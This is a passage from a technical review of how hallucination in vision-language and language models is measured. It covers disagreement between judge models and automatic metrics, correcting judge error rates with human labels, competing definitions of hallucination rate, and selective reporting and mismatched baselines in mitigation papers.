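|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.3 | 46.1 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Janus Pro 7B | 37.5 | 32.7 | 65.6 | 66.5 |

The LLaVA-1.5-7B baseline of 47.9 is much higher than the 31.3 that Fazli and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, so the AMBER baseline probably used sampling. In that case, part of the 11.6-point gain may come from the plausibility constraint, which HalTrapper shares with other contrastive methods. VCD also improved on this baseline, by 9.8 points. On Janus Pro, VCD matched HalTrapper, with a Hal of 32.5 and a Cover of 66.2. HalTrapper did clearly better only on Qwen2-VL-7B, where it lowered Hal by 4.2 points and Cover by 0.9, while VCD raised Hal by 2.9.

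## Disagreement between automatic metrics and judge models

POPE and CHAIR score a model's output with fixed rules, but benchmarks with open-ended answers usually need a similarity formula or a second model to decide which answers are hallucinations. Two such scorers can produce very different hallucination rates for the same answers, so a mitigation method may gain several points with one scorer and nothing with another.

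### How well automatic metrics agree

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six kinds of metric on dialogue and question answering:

- Word-overlap scores, such as ROUGE-L, count the words that an answer shares with a reference text.
- Similarity scores, such as K-BERTScore, compare numerical representations of the answer and the source text.
- UniEval is a trained model that rates an answer's consistency with the facts.
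- Q² generates questions from the answer and checks whether the source text leads to the same replies.
- Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue to recognise replies that the source doesn't support. Kulkarni and colleagues group it with a judge model, which picks one of five descriptions of how the answer relates to the source. They call the judge GPT-4, but their appendix gives its name as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model.
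- An ensemble combines five of these scores.

The researchers scored answers from 37 language models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on two datasets, FaithDial and TruthfulQA. These answers have no human labels, so the researchers checked the metrics on existing answers with known labels from two other datasets, Begin and HaluEval. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and supported answers according to how common each type is. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

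| Dataset | Judge | Critic | K-BERTScore | Q² | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU dialogues | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Q² is the best of these metrics on HaluEval's questions and the worst on the CMU dialogues. Critic does well on all three Begin sets but no better than chance on HaluEval. The judge is best on only two of the five sets, but it scores at least 0.66 on all of them and has the highest average (0.74, just above the ensemble's 0.73).

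Some metrics scored well without separating hallucinated replies from faithful ones. On TopicalChat, UniEval and K-BERTScore each labelled all but one of 3,805 replies as hallucinations, yet both scored 0.74, higher than the judge, because most replies in that set are hallucinations. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on purpose, so a metric that detects them may not detect ordinary mistakes as well.

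The metrics' scores correlated weakly with one another on most datasets, and the judge and UniEval had a moderate negative correlation on Begin. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on the choice of metric. On TruthfulQA, the judge's scores improved significantly with model size, while K-BERTScore showed no significant effect (p = 0.12). Other effects were less sensitive to the metric. For example, greedy decoding and beam search produced fewer hallucinations than sampling by most metrics.

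### Hallucination detectors rescored with a judge

A hallucination detector uses a model's probabilities or activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE-L for this. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored six detectors using a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of ROUGE-L. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open (3,610 questions), TriviaQA (3,842) and SQuAD (4,150).

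ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, and computes an F1 from its length. The paper followed earlier work in treating an answer with an F1 below 0.3 as a hallucination. In one of its examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813" has a precision of 1/12 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.15 and it counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so any answer longer than five words counts as a hallucination. When the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 and is not counted as one.

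The table gives each detector's average AUC (also called AUROC) over the three question sets, with no example answers in the prompt. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Eigenscore and eRank are computed from the model's activations. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the answer.

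| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every detector on both models because the labels depend heavily on length. Eigenscore's values also correlate with length, at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, which probably explains much of its apparent success. With judge labels, semantic entropy ranks first on both models. Switching from ROUGE to judge labels lowers the scores of all six detectors on Mistral but slightly raises three of the six on Llama, so ROUGE labels don't inflate every detector's score.

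The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% performance drop for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the paper divided the difference by the new, lower value. Dividing by the original value gives a drop of 31%. Because an AUC of 0.5 is chance, a better measure than either percentage is the drop in perplexity's advantage over chance, which fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

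Answer length remains a useful baseline when a judge model provides the labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. On Llama, its AUC was 0.721, lower than Eigenscore (0.747) and semantic entropy (0.773).

In the same data, the two scorers disagree about whether adding example answers to the prompt reduced errors. This disagreement matters more for mitigation, because adding examples is a simple way to try to reduce them.

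| Questions | Model | Accuracy by ROUGE, without → with examples | Accuracy by judge, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2 → 28.1 | 43.2 → 29.2 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8 → 20.9 | 39.0 → 35.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2 → 22.0 | 25.0 → 18.3 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8 → 16.0 | 25.3 → 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8 → 63.7 | 71.1 → 69.4 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0 → 53.8 | 64.8 → 69.7 |

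The examples helped by up to 24.8 points as measured by ROUGE, with gains in all six cases, but they helped in only one case as measured by the judge. The examples are very short ("Paris", "Seven"), so they probably taught the models to write answers of a length that scores well on ROUGE.

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to find out whether the judge or ROUGE was closer to human judgment. They marked 70 answers as hallucinations and 130 as correct. The judge and ROUGE each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but the judge wrongly flagged 24 correct answers (18%), while ROUGE wrongly flagged 100. These counts match the published precision, recall and agreement. The judge was clearly better, but the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which it and ROUGE disagreed, so these error rates don't apply to a random sample. The judge's false flags also make its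 labels an imperfect standard for scoring the detectors.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Two numbers describe a judge that labels each answer as hallucinated or not. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of good answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true hallucination rate is h, the observed rate r is on average:

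r = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

The first term covers the hallucinations the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. In the 200 answers above, h was 35%, s was 95.7% and c was 81.5%, so the judge reported a hallucination rate of 45.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent formula for the share of correct answers.

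If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two methods, the gap between them shrinks, as it does with random label errors:

observed gap = (s + c − 1) × true gap

Suppose an evaluator flags 80% of hallucinated answers (s) and passes 90% of faithful ones (c). A method that lowers the true hallucination rate from 30% to 25% then lowers the observed rate from 31% to 27.5%, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.5. The observed change is in the right direction, but detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many questions.

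If a judge's error rates differ between two methods, it can report a gap even when both hallucinate equally often. Suppose both methods hallucinate on 30% of questions, and the judge catches 80% of the hallucinations from each. One method writes plainly, and the judge's specificity on its answers is 90%. The other adds explanations that the judge sometimes mistakes for unsupported claims, which lowers specificity to 87%. The observed hallucination rates are then 31.0% and 33.1%, a false gap of about 2 points. Adding questions makes this gap look more certain, because its size stays the same while its confidence interval shrinks.

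*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger distortions on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have known answers. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. On mathematics questions, the models were within 0.3 points of each other, but the raw scores put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. All four 95% intervals excluded zero, so an ordinary significance test would have supported the wrong conclusion each time. These tests measured correctness rather than faithfulness to a source, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

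### Correcting judge scores with human labels

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

h = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate s and c by having people label a small calibration sample that the judge also scores. In the earlier example, an observed rate of 31% gives (0.31 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 30%, as it should. The standard error of the corrected rate has three sources:

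SE(h) = √( r(1 − r)/n + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ) / (s + c − 1)

Here n is the number of answers the judge scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real hallucinations and good answers in the calibration sample. Only the first term shrinks as the judge scores more answers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out. With the numbers above and 100 human-labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval is ±6.8 points even if the judge scores unlimited answers. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,200 human labels.

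Comparing two methods seems to require far fewer labels if the judge's errors are the same on both. The researcher can then divide the observed gap by s + c − 1, and the same 200 labels would give a corrected gap of 5.0 ± 0.7 points, not counting sampling error in the test questions. But checking that the errors are the same requires enough labeled answers from each method.

Fiedler tested this shortcut and two alternatives. One alternative estimates the judge's errors separately for each model. The other, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled average for each model and adjusts it:

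rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

A formula sets λ to keep the variance low. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero, so the estimate is almost the human average. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Shared correction | Separate correction | PPI++ |
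|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made both errors worse. It divides by s + c − 1, so a small divisor magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. On biology, s + c − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ did best but still overstated the lead on biology by 10 points.

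Lee and colleagues prefer the first formula because it stays valid when the calibration sample has a different error rate from the test. This holds only if the judge behaves the same way on both. Mitigation methods often change how a model writes, so Fiedler's evidence favours labelling some answers from each method when comparing them.

Sometimes the judge adds nothing to the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time when half the answers are bad and, by the same formula, about 93% of the time when only a tenth are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test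 of answer quality.

### Agreement with people

Papers often defend a judge by reporting its rate of agreement with people, which can be very high. In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 judge matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 answers from vision-language models. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports 99% agreement between GPT-5-mini and people on factual questions. Three leading judges in that paper gave the same label to 97.7% of the questions that none of them skipped, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview skipped nearly 30%. When answers are short and clearly right or wrong, the choice of judge may hardly matter.

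High agreement with people is weaker evidence that a judge is reliable when most answers are correct. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time, but its s + c − 1 is zero. If two methods each supply half the answers, even a judge that is right on 97% of them can create a false gap of up to six points between the methods. The gap reaches six points when all the judge's errors are on one method's answers and go in the same direction.

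*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asks vision-language models about objects that are absent from an image but resemble something in it, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. Its judge model, Qwen3.5-Flash, agreed with a human check on 95.5% of 200 answers. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded the answers of all ten models, Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 82.9% to 78.3% and from second place to fourth, while no other model's score moved by more than 2.5 points.

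The cause was that Seed often said the object was absent and then described the position of something else, and the new judge was stricter about such mixed answers. On the hardest quarter of the questions, Seed's score fell by 14.3 points, or 37 answers out of 258. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place, so its earlier lead was not due to the Qwen judge favouring its own model family.

### Replacing the judge

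Changing the judge model usually affects the size of a gain more than its direction. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) tested a system that revises answers in three stages. On the harder prompts, its main score rose by 0.378 with the original judge, 0.274 with Gemma 4 and 0.200 with Qwen 3. The new judges also used a revised scoring guide, so not all of the difference comes from the model. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests a different skill, found that GPT-5.5 ranked first on one task with all three judges, but its lead was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

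These leads were large enough to remain under a new judge, but a gain of one or two points might not be. On MMHal-Bench, a two-point gain disappears if the new judge gives a different verdict on two answers, and scores also vary between repeated runs.

Judges can disagree far more than this about the hallucination rate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges examine 200 answers from each of two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach. The rates ranged from 3.5%, when Granite-4.2-30B judged one model, to 39%, when GPT-6.1 Sol judged the other. For 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags, at least one other judge agreed. Granite did not flag 79 answers that at least two other judges flagged. Without expert labels, there is no way to tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol found hallucinations that the others missed or raised false alarms.

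Rankings are sometimes more stable than individual labels when the judge model changes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen one on HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark. In nine comparisons, the rankings of hallucination detectors under the two judges had correlations of 0.906 to 0.995, even though the judges gave the same label to only 72% of Mistral 7B's long answers.

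Judges that agree may share the same mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) studied a system in which several AI agents work together. The original judge flagged an agent's output even if it only reported a teammate's false claim. Three new judges largely reproduced those flags when they counted every mention of a false claim (κ of 0.65 to 0.72, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect). When they counted only claims that the agent itself made, κ fell to between 0.36 and 0.41. The difference came from what the scoring rule counted as a hallucination, since the judges could read the outputs well enough.

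### Competing definitions of a hallucination rate

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares two definitions of hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains anything the reference answer doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim. The two differ when an answer adds something true. If the reference is "1813", an answer that adds that Jane Austen wrote the book is hallucinated under the first definition but not the second.

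The first definition suits summaries, which should stick to their source. It works poorly for factual questions with one-word reference answers, but researchers still use it for them. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues' judge labeled TruthfulQA answers as hallucinations if they were consistent with the correct answers but contained more information.

Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers for factual correctness: 300 questions, each answered by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, with strong agreement (κ = 0.81). Seven judge models scored the answers using separate prompts for faithfulness and factual correctness. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 overstated the hallucination rate by 36 to 48 points, depending on the answering model, and flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 overstated the rate by 3 to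 7 points with the same prompt, apparently because it applied the instruction less strictly. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4's error was at most 8 points and Claude's at most 3.

The choice of prompt also changes the gap between models. According to the human labels, Mistral's hallucination rate was 6.3 points higher than Llama's. The table gives the gap under each of four judges, calculated from their published error counts.

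| Judge | Gap with the faithfulness prompt | Gap with the factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The answers are the same throughout, so all the variation comes from the judge and the prompt. Even with the better prompt, the reported gap ranges from about half to almost twice the human figure. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 12% of Llama's good answers and 27% of Mistral's, which were longer. This 15-point difference in specificity is five times the one in the earlier example. In a separate test with the faithfulness prompt, removing the extra material from answers cut the share of good answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

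Definitions also differ on refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while other tests count it as a success. The choice matters for its NQ-Open results, where Llama refused 139 questions without example answers in the prompt and 692 with them.

| Definition of the hallucination rate | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and refusals, as a share of all questions | 56.8% | 70.8% |
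| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 93.2% | 72.9% |

The examples made hallucination much worse under the first definition, made almost no difference under the second, and reduced it by 20 points under the third.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses the last definition for the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

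Astra ranks below Opus on this measure, but counting wrong answers as a share of all questions could reverse their order. If Opus answered half the questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 25% of all questions. Astra would give fewer wrong answers than that if it answered more than about 58% of questions correctly. If Argon also answered half correctly, Astra would have to answer almost 97% correctly to match it.

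The gap between Astra and Argon is also far too large to be noise. Even if each rate came from only 100 questions, a 55-point difference would be more than ten standard errors. Judge error alone could produce the gap only if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differed between the two models by at least 55 points.

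## Selective reporting and the choice of baseline

The judge model is one of many choices that can change a result. If researchers make these choices after seeing the scores, they can publish the most favourable version of a comparison without inventing any data. The table shows how much each choice can affect results on small open models.

| Choice | Example | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
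| Benchmark and split | VCD, greedy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy | +1.5 points on COCO's random split, −1.5 on average over all nine splits | Yin and colleagues |
| Metric | Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B, A-OKVQA random split | Accuracy −0.1, F1 +0.9 | Yin and colleagues |
| Model | VCD, greedy, COCO random split | +1.5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, +2.5 on LLaVA-1.5-13B | Yin and colleagues |
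| Token limit | Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S | 21.0 at 64 tokens, 46.2 at 512 | Xing and colleagues |
| Decoding mode | CMAC on LLaVA-OneVision, POPE popular split | +3.3 over sampling, +1.3 over greedy decoding | *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* |
| Hyperparameters | CMAC with four values of one setting, CHAIR-S | 47.0 to 49.1 | *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* |
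| Image subset | Two random sets of 500 images, CHAIR-S near 50% | A gap of up to 6.2 points, 95% of the time | Calculated |
| Seed | LookBack's lead over its best rival | 1.6 points in the original run, none in two added runs | Cho and colleagues |

Researchers can make such choices in good faith. Someone who tries three prompts and keeps the one that "works" may not think of it as a statistical decision. *questionable practices ml*, an online list of ways to get misleading results in machine learning, has names for several of these habits. A "golden seed" is the best seed kept after training with many, and "prompt nerfing" is leaving a baseline with a badly tuned prompt.

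### How much a free choice adds

Suppose a researcher tests ten variants of a method that are all equally good, and each measured gain has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of the ten will score 1.54σ above their true value. If the noise in any two variants' gains has correlation ρ, the expected excess is:

excess = e_k × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here e_k depends on the number of variants, k. It is 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.82 for eighteen.

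On one POPE split, if 10% of answers change, the measured gain has a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.58 points, and the best of ten variants with no real effect would show a gain of 0.9 points on average. For CHAIR-S on 500 captions, if 20% change status, σ is 2 points and the best variant's average gain is 3.1 points. These figures assume independent noise, but variants tested on the same images against the same baseline usually have correlated noise. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the average gains fall to 0.6 and 2.2 points.

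Significance tests have the same problem. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false positive. Half of the false positives would be apparent losses, so the chance of at least one false gain is 22%. A paper that tests three models on nine POPE splits makes 27 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 75%, but the true chance is lower because POPE's splits share questions.

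Three corrections for multiple tests are standard. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and applies that threshold to every p-value. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 5% divided by the number of tests remaining, and stops at the first failure. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts as significant. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with 5% × i/m, finds the largest p-value that passes, and accepts it and all smaller ones. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

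Here are the thresholds for five made-up p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 0.011 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| 0.015 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, pass | 0.030, pass |
| 0.030 | 0.010, fail | 0.025, fail | 0.040, pass |
| 0.200 | 0.010, fail | not tested | 0.050, fail |

VCD's 1.5-point gain on POPE's random split has a p-value of about 0.0095 if 10% of answers changed. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests but not for six. Correcting for ten tests raises the number of questions needed to detect a one-point gain with 80% power from about 7,800 to 13,300.

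Corrections for multiple testing only work if the researcher counts every test, including the unpublished ones. They also don't change the estimated gain of the selected variant, which is still too high on average. Choosing the variant on one set of images and measuring its gain on another removes this bias.

### Two scores for one baseline

LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding has a CHAIR-S of 21.6 in Yin and colleagues' reanalysis and 50.0 in Bendre and colleagues'. If both teams used 500 images, the gap is almost ten standard errors, so the choice of images alone can't explain it.

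Bendre and colleagues report using 500 COCO validation images, the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Yin and colleagues don't state the prompt, token limit or number of images for their CHAIR test. They also don't name the model in their table, though it is probably LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they use in most of their examples.

Scores from other papers suggest what happened. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports the same model's greedy scores at three token limits.

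| Source | Token limit | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Not stated | 21.6 | 7.2 |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | 64 | 21.3 | 6.6 |
| Xing and colleagues | 64 | 21.0 | 6.2 |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | 128 | 46.9 | 13.3 |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | 256 | 47.9 | 13.6 |
| Xing and colleagues | 512 | 46.2 | 12.9 |
| Fazli and colleagues | 512 | 46.6 | 14.8 |
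| Bendre and colleagues | 1,024 | 50.0 | 13.9 |

Both of Yin and colleagues' scores are close to those at a 64-token limit, so a limit of about that size is the most likely explanation. A prompt for a short description could have had the same effect. A limit above 128 tokens has little effect, because most captions end before they reach it.

### Copied and mismatched baselines

Reusing a published baseline saves computing time, but it is only safe if the settings match. Suppose a new method has a CHAIR-S of 20 at a limit of 64 tokens. It improves on Yin and colleagues' baseline by 1.6 points and on Bendre and colleagues' by 30, but almost all of the 30-point improvement comes from the difference in token limits.

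Published scores for rival methods vary just as widely. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a CHAIR-S of 20.3 for VCD on LLaVA-1.5, while Bendre and colleagues report 57.2 and Jeong and colleagues report 59.0. OPERA, a method based on beam search, scores 17.6 in *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026), which uses a 64-token limit, and 51.2 in Jeong and colleagues' table. A method that scored 40 would look far better or far worse than OPERA depending on which paper's figure it was compared with.

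Even the direction of an effect can differ between papers. *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* reports that VCD improves CHAIR-S from 25.4 to 22.0 at 64 tokens, though its table seems to have the CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I labels swapped. In Yin and colleagues' sampling test, with similar scores, VCD worsens CHAIR-S from 23.2 to 25.8. A researcher could therefore cite VCD as either better or worse than no mitigation.

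Copying a baseline score from another paper also adds noise, even when the settings match. If the two papers use different images, the comparison is no longer paired. For CHAIR-S near 50% on 500 captions, the standard error of the gain rises from about 2.0 points to about 3.2, assuming that 20% of captions would switch between having and not having a hallucination in a paired test.

Readers can sometimes tell when a paper has copied scores from earlier work. In the POPE table for CMAC, the baseline and VCD scores for LLaVA-1.5 on the random split match those Leng and colleagues published in 2023. According to a note, the researchers ran ICD themselves, so they probably copied the other two rows. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) makes copied scores easier to identify by marking the scores in its main table that the researchers reproduced under a single setting.

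Some papers run every method themselves but use different decoding rules for different methods. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) pairs VCD with sampling, OPERA with beam search and its own method with greedy decoding. *Beyond Visual Enhancement* (2026) also runs each rival with a decoding rule from that rival's original paper. This is defensible, since a method may work badly under a rule its designers never intended, but differences in scores then reflect both the method and the decoding rule.

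A baseline for each decoding rule lets readers separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of the decoding rule, and *Same Attention, Different Truths* includes baselines for all three rules. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* mostly avoids this confound by using greedy decoding for every intervention except OPERA, with the same prompts and token limit throughout.

### Weak baselines

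A weak baseline makes it easier to show a gain. On yes-or-no questions, sampling is a weak baseline because it sometimes picks the answer to which the model assigns a lower probability. Any method that makes sampling less random, as the plausibility constraint does, can recover some of the lost accuracy.

*Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* tests CMAC on LLaVA-OneVision against both kinds of baseline.

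| POPE split | Sampling | Sampling with CMAC | Greedy | Greedy with CMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.18 | 89.52 | 90.10 | 90.45 |
| Popular | 84.07 | 87.32 | 87.81 | 89.12 |
| Adversarial | 80.99 | 83.69 | 84.17 | 84.93 |

CMAC's average gain is 2.8 points over sampling and 0.8 over greedy decoding. On all three splits, CMAC with sampling scores lower than the unmodified model with greedy decoding. For these questions, switching from sampling to greedy decoding would therefore improve answers more than adding CMAC and continuing to sample, and it requires no extra compute.

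How large such gains can be depends on the model. In Yin and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding beats sampling by 3.4 to 3.5 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 1.7 points on Qwen-VL.

A rival method can also be a weak baseline if its settings don't suit the task. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAI has a better CHAIR-S than their own method (42.4 against 44.8). But PAI's F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions is 18.9, against 74.8 for the unmodified model. An F1 that low suggests the model answered "yes" to almost everything. PAI strengthens attention to the image, and a setting that works for captions may be too strong for short answers. If so, the low F1 reflects the setting more than the method.

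### An audit from mathematical reasoning

The nearest audit of reporting practice covers language models for mathematics, not hallucination. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings used to test 21 open models on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions. It doesn't count how many papers report error bars, so it can't show how common error bars are in hallucination research.

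The listed settings varied widely. Developers averaged scores over at least 16 runs for 12 models and over four or five runs for five models. They used a single run for three models, and one entry doesn't give the number of runs. The sampling temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7 and the token limit from 3,000 to 32,768. The developers used at least seven software packages for scoring.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models with 20 seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points, and one question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. When they retested recent 1.5-billion-parameter models under common settings, many scored well below their published results, and the improvements over the starting model were within the range of that model's scores across seeds.

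The gains from training models on worked solutions held up consistently, but reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added little to models that had already had this training.

The seed results don't apply directly to POPE, which has short answers and 100 times as many questions per split. The variation in settings is more relevant, because hallucination papers also differ in token limits, prompts and decoding rules.

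The audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues recommends tuning the temperature for each model and comparing the best results, but this could also introduce selection. They tried 11 temperatures, and choosing the best one would inflate the score unless the tuning used questions outside the test set.

### Demonstrated and suspected selection

A paper demonstrates selection when it shows that its researchers chose a setting using the same benchmark on which they report the gain. The CMAC researchers, for example, compared three strengths of the contrastive adjustment on POPE's popular split and four values of another setting on POPE and CHAIR, all with LLaVA-1.5.

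The published comparisons make it possible to estimate how much this selection helped. The chosen strength gave a greedy accuracy of 86.33%, against 86.27% and 85.85% for the other two, so choosing it added very little. The chosen value of the other setting had the best CHAIR-S, about one point better than the average of the four values tested, although a different value would have scored 0.3 points higher on POPE. Selection may therefore have added about a point to CMAC's caption result on LLaVA-1.5. It is less likely to have inflated the gains on LLaVA-OneVision, because the published tuning used a different model.

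CMAC's results for LLaVA-1.5 are suspicious, but they don't prove selective reporting. POPE's three COCO splits use the same "yes" questions, so a method's recall should be nearly identical on all of them. In the CMAC table, VCD's recall is 83.3% on every split, while CMAC's is 84.3% on the random split, 80.5% on the popular split and 80.3% on the adversarial split. The drop from the random to the popular split is 57 answers out of 1,500, which is more than sampling would normally produce. Those 57 answers add 1.9 points to CMAC's accuracy on the random split.

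Either different settings for the random split or a mix-up between runs would explain this. In the same table, recall for ICD, a rival method, is 73.4% on the random split, 82.5% on the popular split and 73.1% on the adversarial split. Since ICD's results have the same kind of inconsistency, careless record-keeping seems at least as likely as selective reporting.

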